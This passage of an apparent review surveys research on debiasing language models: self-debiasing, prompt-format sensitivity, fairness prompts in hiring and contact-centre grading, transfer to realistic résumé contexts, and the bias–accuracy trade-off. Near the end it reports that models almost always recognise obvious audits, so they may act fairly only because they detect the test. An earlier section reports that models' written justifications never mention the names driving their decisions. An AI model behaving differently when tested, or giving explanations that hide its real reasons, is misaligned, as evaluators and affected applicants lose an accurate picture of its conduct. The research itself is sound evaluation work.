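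Both versions worked well on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model. Across 15,556 ambiguous BBQ questions, explanation lowered the bias score from 0.136 to 0.045, and asking again lowered it to 0.023. Accuracy rose from 0.698 to 0.838 with explanation and to 0.821 with asking again. Both measures improved partly because the model abstained more often, but its remaining wrong answers also followed the stereotype less often. Dividing each bias score by the error rate shows that about 72% of wrong answers followed the stereotype at first, 64% after explanation and 56% after asking again.

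In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tried the same two methods on the open-weight Llama 3 8B, using WinoBias, where the model decides which of two occupations a pronoun refers to. The bias score is the size of the gap between how often the model picks an occupation when the pronoun is male and when it is female, averaged over 40 occupations. Both methods raised the score, from 27.79 without debiasing to 29.03 with explanation and 29.59 with asking again.

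Sivakumar and colleagues also ran a control that put irrelevant sentences such as "all people are alive" in front of the question, and the score averaged 28.89. Explanation scored only 0.14 points higher than this control, and asking again scored 0.70 higher. The control is imperfect because it adds one sentence to a single prompt, while self-debiasing takes two rounds. Still, the small differences suggest that self-debiasing had almost no effect on this model's bias, rather than made it worse. The most effective plain instruction they tried scored 25.83, about three points below the control.

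Two other methods had much larger effects on Llama 3 8B. One asks the question with neutral placeholders in place of the key terms, then asks it again with the original terms. It cut the score to 5.67. The other tells the model the opposite of the stereotype, such as that most flutists are men and most drummers are women. It cut the score to 9.33, but the model's leanings across occupations then correlated negatively (−0.47) with its original ones. Because the score ignores the direction of each gap, replacing large stereotyped gaps with smaller reversed ones counts as an improvement. Neither method was reliable on other models. In Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B, placeholders left the pattern of leanings almost unchanged, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93.

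A model can also reason before it answers. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models lists of words, such as words about careers and families, and had them attach one of two names, such as Ben or Julia, to each. A score of 1 means that every choice followed the stereotype, and 0 means no lean. They covered 15 stereotypes and ran each test 50 times:

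| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning | How reasoning was switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 | A different model (o3 instead of GPT-4.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 | A built-in setting |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 | A built-in setting |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 | A prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning |

Llama is the only open-weight model in the table and the only one whose reasoning came from a prompt. Its score did not change, and Gemini's change was not statistically significant. The comparison cannot show whether Llama failed to benefit because of the model itself or because prompting is a less effective way to get reasoning than training. The GPT row doesn't measure a debiasing effect as defined above, because it compares two different models.

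Newer methods give the model more guidance on how to revise. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) turned five interventions that reduce stereotyping in people into procedures for language models. They delivered these as solved examples, further training, or guided revision of the model's own answer. Across three models and five bias benchmarks, guided revision and revision combined with training had the two best average ranks. In the best case, average bias was 2% with 90% accuracy on reasoning tests. This is the most encouraging recent result for self-revision, although a method with a good average rank could still make some model worse on some benchmark.

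### Twelve instructions in ten formats

The most direct evidence on whether an instruction's effect survives a change of format comes from Hida and colleagues. They wrote 12 debiasing prompts by combining three choices:

| Choice | Options | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Stereotypes in general, gender stereotypes, or gender stereotypes in occupations | "Gender stereotypes in occupations are discrimination." |
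| Style | A plain statement or an instruction | "Note that the sentence avoids stereotypes." |
| Negation | With or without a negative | "Gender stereotypes aren't fair." |

They first checked the prompts on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, where the ideal score is 50. All 12 lowered the StereoSet score, from 69.63 to between 66.23 and 68.96. On CrowS-Pairs, nine lowered the score and three raised it slightly, including "Note that the sentence does not rely on stereotypes."

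They then placed each prompt at the start of BBQ gender questions, with four solved examples, in the same ten formats they had used to measure prompt sensitivity. Without any debiasing prompt, 11 of the 26 models had an average bias score above 5 in ambiguous contexts. All 12 prompts lowered that average in six of these models. In the other five, at least one prompt lowered it and at least one raised it. Gemma2-9B averaged 25.39 without a debiasing prompt and between 21.55 and 33.78 with one, depending on the prompt.

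In disambiguated contexts, some models became more biased against the stereotype. Llama3.2-3B-Instruct already leaned that way, with a score of −9.13, and all 12 prompts moved its score further from zero, to between −10.40 and −14.88.

Recent instruction-tuned models tended to score lower when the prompt was phrased as an instruction, contained a negative or was about occupations. Hida and colleagues suggest that a negative may act as a stronger prohibition. These results are weak grounds for choosing a particular sentence because they are averages over groups of prompts, and a lower score could also mean that the model leaned further against the stereotype.

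Hida and colleagues tested whether the best prompt in one format is also the best in another. They ranked the 12 prompts by bias score within each format and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. Every prompt within a format has the same baseline, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by debiasing effect. For Llama3.1-8B-Instruct in ambiguous contexts, τ between pairs of formats ranged from 0.62 to 0.95. For Gemma2-2B in disambiguated contexts, it ranged from −0.45 to 0.51. A τ of −0.45 means that the two formats ordered about 48 of the 66 pairs of prompts differently.

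The stability of the ranking depends strongly on how much the prompts differ in the first place. The table shows this for seven of the ten models with published correlations, in ambiguous contexts:

| Model | Score without a debiasing prompt | Range across the 12 prompts | Lowest and highest τ between formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 22.98 | 2.54 to 21.60 | 0.62 to 0.95 |
| Gemma2-9B | 25.39 | 21.55 to 33.78 | 0.46 to 0.92 |
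| Gemma2-9B-Instruct | 1.02 | −2.64 to 3.89 | 0.54 to 0.96 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 11.29 | 4.24 to 9.49 | 0.23 to 0.84 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 1.62 | −1.26 to 1.62 | 0.05 to 0.88 |
| Gemma2-2B | 5.32 | 3.94 to 6.00 | −0.42 to 0.60 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 5.94 | 3.99 to 5.33 | −0.43 to 0.51 |

In the four models whose prompts spread over more than five points, τ never fell below 0.23. In the other six, the spread was under three points and each model's lowest τ was between −0.47 and 0.05. A gap of two points corresponds to a net change of about 20 answers out of 1,008, so some of the reversals probably involve prompts that hardly differ. The ranges aren't enough to confirm this, however, because they are averages over the ten formats. If a prompt helped in some formats and harmed in others, averaging would hide the difference and make the range look small.

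The correlations show that a developer can't assume the best prompt in one format will be the best in another. A reversed ranking doesn't prove that a prompt helps in one format and harms in another, because all 12 prompts could lower bias in both formats and still rank in a different order.

### When everyone gets the same answer

Nguyen and Tan tested debiasing prompts on their paired-applicant tasks. The admissions task gives the model a university and an applicant's name, grade average, and number of extracurricular activities and strong recommendation letters, and the model answers yes or no. The hiring task gives it a role and an applicant's name, years of experience, degree and number of referrals. The tasks cover 20 universities and 40 roles, with 100 names for each of four racial groups and randomly chosen qualifications.

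The next table shows the bias score and, in brackets, the share of applications accepted. The shares can be calculated from the changes that Nguyen and Tan report, because Gemma rejected everyone under some prompts and Llama accepted everyone under others.

| Added sentence | Gemma 2B, admissions | Gemma 2B, hiring | Llama 3.2 3B, admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.54 (55.4%) | 8.55 (64.4%) | 14.20 (52.3%) |
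| Do not discriminate | 19.60 (30.2%) | 20.34 (44.1%) | 0.87 (99.4%) |
| Do not discriminate, it is illegal and unethical | 23.07 (42.0%) | 20.63 (28.4%) | 0.05 (99.9%) |
| No support for affirmative action | 0.00 (0%) | 0.00 (0%) | 16.52 (80.3%) |
| "Very" important, once | 5.49 (3.8%) | 0.00 (0%) | 0.00 (100%) |
| "Very" important, four times | 0.12 (0.2%) | 0.00 (0%) | 0.00 (100%) |

The plain instruction not to discriminate increased Gemma's admissions bias by almost half and more than doubled its hiring bias. Adding that discrimination is illegal increased the admissions bias further. Other sentences brought the score to or near zero, but only because Gemma rejected nearly everyone. Llama instead accepted nearly everyone. In hiring, each of the six sentences that Nguyen and Tan tried cut Llama's bias score from 26.79 to below 2 while raising its acceptance rate by about 30 percentage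 points.

A model that gives every applicant the same answer treats all races equally, but its answer no longer depends on name, grades or experience, so it is useless for selecting applicants. If it rejects everyone, an applicant whom the original model would have rejected unfairly is still rejected.

A low score can be misleading even when it is above zero. When Gemma accepted 3.8% of applications, its score was 5.49, less than half the original 13.54, but accepting so few applications also limits how high the score can be. At that acceptance rate, the score is highest if each successful profile is accepted under only one of the four names. Such a profile has a standard deviation of 0.433 and an acceptance rate of 25%, so the highest possible score is about 100 × 0.433 × 3.8/25, or 6.6, compared with about 49 at the original acceptance rate. Gemma's score was close to 6.6, which means that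 most of its few remaining acceptances depended on the name.

Nguyen and Tan require a debiasing method to lower bias while leaving the overall acceptance rate roughly unchanged. No prompt did both, though their edits to the model's internal numbers did better. The acceptance-rate requirement rules out giving every applicant the same answer, but it doesn't rule out every useless rule. A model that accepted the same number of applicants based on an irrelevant detail, such as whether they had an even number of activities, would pass both checks.

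The results also show that a sentence's effect on one task or model is a poor guide to its effect on another. The sentence against affirmative action raised Llama's admissions score from 14.20 to 16.52 but cut its hiring score from 26.79 to 0.65. The plain instruction raised bias in Gemma and nearly eliminated it in Llama, but only because Llama accepted almost everyone. Both models are small, and a larger one might follow the instruction without giving nearly everyone the same answer.

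### Fairness prompts in hiring and contact centres

Two studies from 2026 tried fairness prompts with longer, more detailed inputs. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave models 120 real résumés, varying the names or pronouns, and asked how qualified each candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay. One prompt told the model to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by judging candidates fairly. Another asked it to explain its answer, and a third combined the two instructions. The models, including three sizes of Llama 2 and a Mistral model, were already old when the paper appeared.

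Neither addition consistently reduced bias. Without either addition, women were about 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé across all models, but most models recommended lower pay for them. A prompt that encourages a model to favour women could therefore narrow the pay gap and widen the hiring gap. The prompts worked best on pay, and with one of them Llama 2 13B was up to three times as likely to hire women as men.

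The study's bias measure makes small improvements hard to judge because it mostly shows whether a gap between genders is detectable and reflects little about its size. The measure is built from one minus the p-value of a test for that gap. With thousands of answers for each gender, even a tiny gap gives a p-value near zero and so a bias score near one.

The clearest effect of asking for a reason was fewer hires. Hiring fell by 15% with gendered names and 26% with pronouns, or by 40% and 34% when the prompt already included the fairness statement. As in Nguyen and Tan's tests, the added text changed how often the model answered yes, regardless of its effect on bias.

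Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) got better results in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*. They studied models that grade customer-service calls by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent greeted the customer. They changed one irrelevant detail in a transcript, such as the agent's name, and counted how often the verdict flipped. Without a fairness prompt, the flip rate ranged from 5.4% to 13.0% across 18 models.

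They tried a fairness prompt on eight of these models, and the flip rate fell in seven. It fell by 4.23 percentage points in Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, but by only 1.27 points in Llama 3.2 3B, whose flip rate started at about 13%. It rose by 0.26 points in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They call the improvements "modest", which seems right. The improvements may not be mainly reductions in social bias, because the altered details include the agent's past performance scores, politeness and seniority as well as gender, ethnicity, religion and disability. A flip rate has the same weakness as Nguyen and Tan's score, since a model that answered yes to every question would never flip.

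### Why an instruction can backfire

Researchers have proposed or implied several explanations for these mixed results, but experiments have tested some much more thoroughly than others. The simplest is that any extra text would have the same effect. Sivakumar and colleagues tested this with their irrelevant sentences, which moved Llama 3 8B's score by about one point. That is enough to explain most of the apparent harm from self-debiasing, but far too little to explain the large drops from placeholders or reversed stereotypes.

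Hida and colleagues suggest that some combinations of format and instruction interfere with the model's understanding of the task, but they did not test this. It is plausible for their own prompts, because a model could take "Note that the sentence avoids stereotypes" as a fact about the passage that follows and conclude that the man must be the secretary, when the right answer is "unknown". But confusion can't explain everything, because Gemma2-9B clearly still understood how to answer a question from a passage. It answered at least 81% of the disambiguated questions correctly, on average, under each of the 12 prompts, including the one that raised its ambiguous bias score by eight points.

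For yes-or-no decisions, a shift in the decision threshold fits the evidence better. Suppose a model scores each application, adds three points for a favoured name, and accepts totals of at least 50. The name then matters only for applications that would otherwise score 47 to 49. If 10 of 100 applications fall in that range, the name determines the outcome in 10 cases. Now suppose an instruction makes the model stricter and raises the threshold to 60, and 20 applications score 57 to 59 before the bonus. The name now determines the outcome in 20 cases, although the bonus is still three points. If the threshold rises above every application's score, even with the bonus, the name has no effect on the outcomes.

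This predicts that the bias score should rise and then fall as a model becomes stricter, and Nguyen and Tan's results for Gemma fit. In admissions, the score was 13.54 with 55% accepted, 23.07 with 42%, 19.60 with 30%, 5.49 with 4% and zero with none. Gemma's hiring scores follow the same pattern. Llama's admissions score also rises and then falls as the model becomes more lenient, from 14.20 with 52% accepted to 16.52 with 80% and 0.87 with 99%. An instruction could produce all of these changes without altering how the model treats names.

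The pattern suggests that the threshold is a cause, but neither Nguyen and Tan nor Gerszberg and colleagues tested this. With open weights, a researcher could test it directly by reading the probability that the model gives to "yes", adjusting the cut-off so that the model accepts the same share of applicants with and without the instruction, and checking whether the name still affects decisions as much.

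Alternatively, the instruction may make group membership more salient. The profiles in Nguyen and Tan's tasks include a name but never mention race. The instruction does mention it, which could lead the model to give race more weight. That would fit Gemma's higher scores, but so would a changed threshold, and their experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The irrelevant sentences in *Bias after Prompting* cannot separate them either, because they mention no social group. A suitable control would mention race without asking for fairness.

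Limited, indirect evidence suggests that drawing attention to a group can also reduce bias. Hida and colleagues found that, in some models, prompts that mentioned gender stereotypes in occupations moved scores further towards the anti-stereotyped side than general prompts did. Apsel and Jones found that reasoning reduced bias most for widely recognized stereotypes, such as those linking race with guilt. It had no significant effect for skin tone or weight, where words like "dark" and "fat" have many other uses, and did not reduce associations unrelated to social groups. Models may therefore correct a stereotype more readily when they can recognize it. Whether an instruction then produces a fair answer, an overcorrection or a refusal to choose seems to depend on the model.

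## Transfer: whether a debiasing result holds in realistic contexts and other tasks

An experiment can show that a debiasing method lowers bias on a set of test prompts. Most claims that such a method will also work in real use depend on those prompts resembling real use in every way that matters, and this resemblance is usually assumed.

A debiasing effect transfers if a reduction in bias found with one prompt, context or task also appears with another. The test doesn't have to match realistic use in every detail. For example, a hiring test can leave out the employer's name if the name doesn't affect how the model treats applicants. But nobody knows in advance which details affect the model, so researchers can only establish transfer by changing the details and measuring again.

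### Adding a company to the prompt

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied bias in hiring decisions. They took 120 real résumés from information technology workers, removed nine very long ones, and gave each remaining résumé names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White man or woman, changing nothing else. The model had to say whether to interview the candidate, and the bias score was the difference in interview rates between two groups.

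Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions:

- **Legal reminder:** discrimination by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal.
- **Long warning:** demographic characteristics must not influence the decision, whether for or against historically disadvantaged groups.
- **Hidden assumptions:** the model should check whether a missing requirement is really necessary for the job.
- **Fairness statement:** several paragraphs on equal opportunity, with a warning that a model may consistently favour one group even with good intentions.

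The simple prompts gave no details about the employer. The realistic ones named a company and added a description of its culture from its public careers page. Some also stated that more than 200 people had applied for ten interviews and that only candidates in roughly the top 10% should get one.

The table shows the results for the four open-weight models with simple prompts and with Meta's details added. Gaps are in percentage points, and positive gaps favour Black candidates. The averages cover all four instructions.

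| Model | Average gap, simple | Average gap, Meta | Range across instructions, Meta | Share accepted, simple and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.4 to 3.5 | 95%, 80% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 7.2 to 12.6 | 86%, 54% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 2.8 to 4.5 | 93%, 83% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 4.1 to 14.9 | 87%, 40% |

With simple prompts, every average gap was below two percentage points. Each comparison involved about 222 pairs of applications, so one decision changes the gap by about half a point. When the prompt included details about Meta, the gap in Mistral Small 24B reached 11.6 points, or about 26 more interviews for Black candidates than for White candidates with the same résumés. With these details, all four models also favoured women on average, by up to 6.8 points in Mistral.

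No instruction was best for every model. The one about hidden assumptions left Gemma-3 12B with its smallest racial gap (7.2 points) but Mistral with its largest (14.9). The effects of context were also hard to predict. When Karvonen and Marks replaced Meta with General Motors and added the top-10% rule, Mistral's average gap fell to 5.7 points, while Gemma-2 27B's rose from 2.1 to 5.3.

### What the hiring experiment leaves open

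These results show that bias can remain under an anti-bias instruction, but not whether the instruction reduced it. Every condition that Karvonen and Marks report includes an instruction, so there is no baseline to subtract. An invented example shows why this matters:

| Context | Gap without the instruction | Gap with the instruction | Debiasing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 4 | 1 | −3 |
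| Realistic, first possibility | 15 | 11 | −4 |
| Realistic, second possibility | 8 | 11 | +3 |

A tester who sees only the scores with the instruction will find a gap of 1 point in the simple context and 11 in the realistic one. In the first possibility, the instruction removes slightly more bias than it did in the simple context, but the realistic context adds more than the instruction can remove. In the second, the instruction increases the bias. The 11-point gap is unacceptable either way, but a developer would respond differently to each.

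Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, give a rough idea of the missing baseline. They tested 14 models, with no anti-bias instruction, on pairs of candidate profiles for about 6,000 real job postings. The profiles in each pair differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or White candidate. The largest gap in favour of Black names was 3.0 points, in Llama 3.1 8B. Their prompts included the company's name, job title and location, so naming an employer does not by itself produce a gap of ten points or more in these models. However, the two studies use different models and résumés, so subtracting one result from the other would not give a debiasing effect.

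The models accepted about nine in ten candidates with simple prompts, and far fewer with Meta's details. This difference also makes the gap harder to interpret because, as Nguyen and Tan's results suggested, a stricter cut-off can widen the gap even if the model's preference for some names stays the same.

The averages for three of the four open models fit this explanation. Mistral's gap was 1.9 points when it accepted 87% of candidates, 5.7 at 65% and 11.6 at 40%, and the gaps in Gemma-2 27B and Gemma-3 12B also grew as acceptance fell. Gemma-3 27B accepted fewer candidates under the General Motors prompt than under the Meta prompt, but its gap was smaller.

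Results from the closed models in the same study suggest that the cut-off is only part of the explanation. With the long warning, GPT-4o accepted 69% of candidates under the simple prompt and 61% with Meta's details, yet its racial gap rose from 0.5 to 7.1 points, a large increase for such a small change in strictness. Some models may therefore have had a preference that didn't show under the simple prompts because they accepted nearly everybody, while in others the added context may have created or strengthened one.

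### Which groups the models favour

Whenever realistic details produced a clear bias in Karvonen and Marks's tests, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Meta's careers page includes passages about welcoming people from varied backgrounds, which could have encouraged this bias, but it remained about as large when they deleted those passages for three closed models. The bias also appeared with text from Palantir and a job in Texas.

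Human employers tend to favour White applicants. Gao and colleagues cite a field experiment at 108 large American companies in which the callback rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for White-sounding names. In their own study, the only 2023 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, favoured White names by 2.1 points, but all 13 newer models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names. Most of the newer models also favoured women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports the same preference for women in five models given Japanese résumés, even when the models were instructed to disregard names and gender.

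Small models do not always follow this pattern. In Nguyen and Tan's tests, Gemma 2B favoured White names in university admissions, and Llama 3.2 3B favoured Asian and Latino names in hiring. Size alone can't explain the difference, because Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models in Gao and colleagues' tests, had the strongest preference for Black names. The task probably matters too. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which studied how models choose between names, found that all the models it tested favoured names more associated with White people.

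The wording of a job advertisement can also change a group's advantage. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models rated candidates from 1 to 10. Asian American candidates scored on average 1.10 points higher than White candidates when the advertisement used inclusive language, but only 0.53 points higher when it used language coded to exclude some groups.

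Correcting a model's bias in hiring may not correct its other judgments about the same people. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) had 19 models rate people described in texts that differed only in the name. Every model rated people with Black or Arab names as more hireable than people with White names. But 17 models rated people with Asian names as more intelligent and 18 rated them as less confident, which matches a common stereotype. Most of these differences were too small to be significant in any single model, but their direction was very consistent across models. The study suggests that training may have targeted hiring discrimination specifically, because auditors look for it most often. If so, a hiring test would be a poor guide to how the same model describes people in other tasks.

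### What written reasoning revealed

Karvonen and Marks also asked three closed models for a brief justification before each decision. They report that this removed the bias under the Meta prompt, and that the bias came back with the top-10% rule. Gemini 2.5 Flash fits that description well, with an average racial gap of 8.4 points without reasoning, 0.1 with reasoning, and 7.4 with both reasoning and the rule. GPT-4o fits less well, with gaps of 6.6, 3.9 and 4.6 points in the same three conditions. The Claude results don't show whether reasoning removed the bias, because the tests with and without reasoning used different versions of the model.

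Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the justifications from any condition with a statistically significant bias. Karvonen and Marks then tested Claude 4 Sonnet, which was trained to produce longer reasoning. They examined its reasoning for 63 résumés where changing the demographic details had reversed the decision, and again found no mention of race or gender as a factor.

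In one example, the model accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker with the same résumé. In both explanations, it praised the candidate's technical experience and raised concerns about a government background and an unpolished résumé. It said 20 years of experience outweighed these concerns for Williams, but cited them as the reason to reject Baker. Each explanation is plausible on its own, so a recruiter could detect the bias only by comparing decisions on matched résumés.

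### When default bias persists under a prompt

The hiring experiment changed the context of a decision. Sivakumar and colleagues at Apple studied how far a model's default bias persists when a user gives it a task. Earlier researchers often used one metric for default behaviour and another for the task, so a weak correlation between the two could mean either that the bias had changed or that the metrics measured different things. The Apple team used the same metric for both.

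They used WinoBias, the pronoun test on which they also tried debiasing prompts. For the default measurement, they checked which occupation the model gave the higher probability as a continuation, and for the prompted measurement, they asked it a multiple-choice question. The score is again the gap between male and female pronouns, but here each occupation's score keeps its sign, so a positive score for "carpenter" means that the model associates carpenters with men.

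Across 40 occupations, the correlation between default and prompted scores was at least 0.94 (1 is a perfect linear relationship) in all four models. Sivakumar and colleagues call this persistence of bias from one setting to another "bias transfer". Transfer of a debiasing effect means instead that a reduction in bias persists.

Bias can shrink substantially even when a model's prompted scores correlate highly with its default scores. Suppose a model's default scores for four occupations are 40, 20, −20 and −40, and its prompted scores are 10, 5, −5 and −10. The correlation is 1, but the average size of the bias has fallen from 30 to 7.5. Similarly, Llama 3 70B's average bias fell from 21.96 by default to 11.18 with three solved examples in the prompt, while the correlation remained 0.94.

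Correlations alone can also make the worse treatment look better. Telling Llama 3 70B the opposite of each stereotype changed the correlation to −0.80 but nearly tripled the average bias, from 9.88 to 28.96, because the model became strongly biased in the opposite direction. Replacing key terms with neutral placeholders left the correlation at 0.88 but lowered the average bias to 5.98, so placeholders were the better treatment for this model.

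Under every debiasing prompt, the correlation stayed high in at least one model. Reversed stereotypes made it negative in three models but left it at 0.87 in Falcon 40B when the prompt stated them as applying to everyone. Placeholders lowered it to 0.69 in Llama 3 8B but left it high in the other three. Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that models with stronger reasoning respond better to debiasing. The placeholder results only partly support this, because Llama 3 70B has the best reasoning score of the four but kept a higher correlation than Llama 3 8B.

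The paper reports identical results for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B when the prompt contains no examples, so at least one of the two rows must be wrong. This makes the baseline for Llama 3 8B uncertain, although the control with irrelevant sentences was measured separately. The main finding doesn't depend on these rows, because the correlations with three examples are also at least 0.94 in every model.

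The study suggests that testing a model with one prompt can identify which occupations it stereotypes, but not how strongly it will stereotype them under another prompt. Both measurements used the same kind of sentence, so even this conclusion may not hold for a long conversation or a real résumé.

### Résumés without names

Removing names is a debiasing method, and it would get a perfect score on any test that changes only the name. In practice, its success depends on what else the résumé contains. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, studied this in 18 models, using job descriptions from Singapore. They generated 100 résumés without names and made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. The qualifications stayed the same, and none of the jobs required a particular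 language.

The models could identify the intended groups almost perfectly, scoring 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender on a measure where 1 is perfect. Languages revealed ethnicity, and removing them lowered one model's ethnicity score from 0.972 to 0.130. Gender depended on several weaker clues, such as a robotics club or baking. Real résumés can also reveal demographic identity. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study in which nine open-weight models inferred it from the ordinary prose of résumés that contained no identifying details.

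The clues also affected the models' decisions. Tan and colleagues had each model compare every altered résumé with the original, and separately score all the résumés from 1 to 100. Résumés with Chinese male markers ranked highest on average in both tests. Indian candidates did worst in the direct comparisons, and Malay women did worst in the scoring. The gap between the best- and worst-treated groups averaged about six to seven percentage points.

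Some hobbies may be evidence of a candidate's skills, so not every difference is necessarily unfair. For example, a robotics club could reasonably count in favour of an engineer. But in a further test that changed only the stated language, all four models the team tried still preferred the Chinese-associated version most often. A stronger limitation is that the team deliberately chose stereotypical markers and put several in each résumé. The results show that such markers can influence models, but this probably happens less often with ordinary applications.

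Asking for a short explanation did not reliably help. The average gap between groups rose slightly in both tests, from 0.065 to 0.072 and from 0.063 to 0.072, but some models improved while others got worse, and none of the overall changes in direction was statistically significant. The evidence that explanations have no consistent benefit is stronger than the evidence for the paper's suggestion that they may amplify bias.

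Karvonen and Marks found a similar leak in American résumés. They removed names and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college or a mostly White one. Even with anti-bias instructions, Gemma-3 12B and Mistral Small 24B each favoured candidates from the Black colleges by an average of 7.6 points. Colleges also differ in prestige and location, but the gap shrank when Karvonen and Marks edited the activations that encode race, which suggests race was at least partly responsible.

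### From multiple choice to free text

Most bias benchmarks offer a few fixed answers, but people usually let a chatbot write freely. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) gave Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B the same 360 BBQ questions about gender as multiple choice, as statements to rate for agreement, and as open questions.

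Mistral was the most biased of the three models in multiple choice and the least biased in free text. The difference between formats was larger than the effect of reordering the options or asking for reasoning. A developer choosing the least biased model could therefore pick a different one depending on the answer format.

Bias scores were generally lower when models answered in free text, partly because the models abstained more. Another model sorted the written answers into the original categories, and it counted refusals, vague replies and correct statements that the passage was unclear all as "unknown". The lower scores may reflect more evasive answers rather than weaker stereotypes. With ratings, strong agreement with some stereotypes and strong disagreement with others could average out to near zero, even though few of the model's answers were neutral.

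Other studies found more bias in open formats. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Social Bias for Large Language Models in Open-ended Settings*, tested two closed models on BBQ. On ambiguous questions about social class, GPT-4o's bias score was 0.047 in multiple choice and 0.219 in short answers. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found that bias rose as tasks became more open-ended, with the highest scores in story writing. These tasks differ in how easily a model can avoid the issue. A model asked who is bad at maths can reply that the passage doesn't say, but a model writing a story has to give its characters jobs and personalities.

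That may also be why good benchmark results are weak evidence that a model will avoid stereotypes in free writing. *StereoTales* (2026) notes that Claude Opus scores 99.7% on BBQ, and argues that such tests mainly measure whether a model recognizes a biased answer. A model can recognize biased answers well and still produce stereotypes in a story.

Liu and colleagues tested whether a debiasing method, Composite Prompting, works for both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. It uses four solved examples to teach a model to decide first whether the context settles the question. On disambiguated questions, it raised GPT-3.5's multiple-choice accuracy in all 11 categories but lowered its short-answer accuracy in all 11, for example from 90.6% to 60.6% for age. Bias scores on ambiguous questions fell close to zero in both formats for most categories, so the reduction in bias transferred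 but the gain in accuracy did not. The solved examples resemble multiple-choice questions, which may have made them less suitable for written answers. GPT-4o did better, with short-answer accuracy rising in some categories and falling in others.

An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, compared rating and ranking in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models and changed only the applicants' names. Minority applicants still had an advantage in ratings, but it was about half as large as in the earlier study, and the hiring results ruled out a ranking penalty as large as the earlier one. Being listed first helped candidates as much as any demographic difference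 did.

The models also almost always identified an obvious audit as an audit. This weakens the assumption that test prompts resemble real use, because recruiters rarely see two applications identical except for the name. A model that treats such a pair equally may be doing so because it detected the test. Showing the model one application at a time, as Karvonen and Marks did, removes that particular clue.

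### What would count as successful transfer

To show that a debiasing effect transfers, a researcher needs to measure the same model's bias with and without the method, both in the original test and in a new context that wasn't used to develop the method. The effect transfers if the method moves the bias closer to zero in both contexts. If the model shows no bias in the new context without the method, a low score there with the method is not evidence of transfer.

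Whether a method transfers is a separate question from how much bias remains. Suppose a method lowers a gap from 4 points to 1 in a simple test and from 15 to 11 in a realistic one. The method has transferred, and its effect is slightly larger in the realistic test, but an employer should not use the resulting model because a gap of 11 points is still large. Conversely, a model may be fair enough in the new context even though the method contributed nothing.

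The method must also leave the model able to perform the task. In hiring, the acceptance rate should also stay roughly unchanged in the new context, as Nguyen and Tan require, and better-qualified candidates should still do better. In writing tasks, a model that refuses to write the story would fail this requirement.

A test of transfer should vary the context in the ways that real use does. Five paraphrases of one BBQ question are a weak test because they share the same passage, options and obvious purpose. Moving from BBQ to a résumé with a company description is a much stronger test. Success in one new context is still limited evidence, as Mistral's results under the Meta and General Motors prompts show, so it is better to test several.

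Some methods meet part of this standard. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) presents a prompting method that targets common failures in models' written reasoning. In two reasoning models, one of them the small open-weight R1-Qwen-7B, it achieved the lowest average bias of the methods compared on BBQ, StereoSet and BOLD, which tests free text. Lower bias in both fixed answers and free text is better evidence of transfer than a lower score on BBQ alone. But all three benchmarks were built to detect stereotypes, so the result doesn't show whether the method would also work on a hiring decision when the prompt includes details about the employer.

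## The accuracy trade-off on bias benchmarks: abstaining more and answering less

A debiasing effect can transfer to new contexts while the model gets worse at the task itself. Researchers often call this a trade-off between bias and accuracy, but they use the phrase for at least three different claims, and the evidence for each is very different:

- **Accurate prompts are more biased.** Among ordinary prompts with no debiasing text, those that produce more right answers also produce more bias.
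- **The two kinds of accuracy conflict.** Prompts that make a model better at answering "unknown" in ambiguous contexts make it worse at answering in disambiguated ones.
- **Debiasing lowers accuracy.** A model gives fewer right answers with a debiasing method than without it.

Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a debiasing prompt could make a model less accurate even if bias and accuracy were unrelated across ordinary prompts.

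### Accuracy and bias across ordinary prompts

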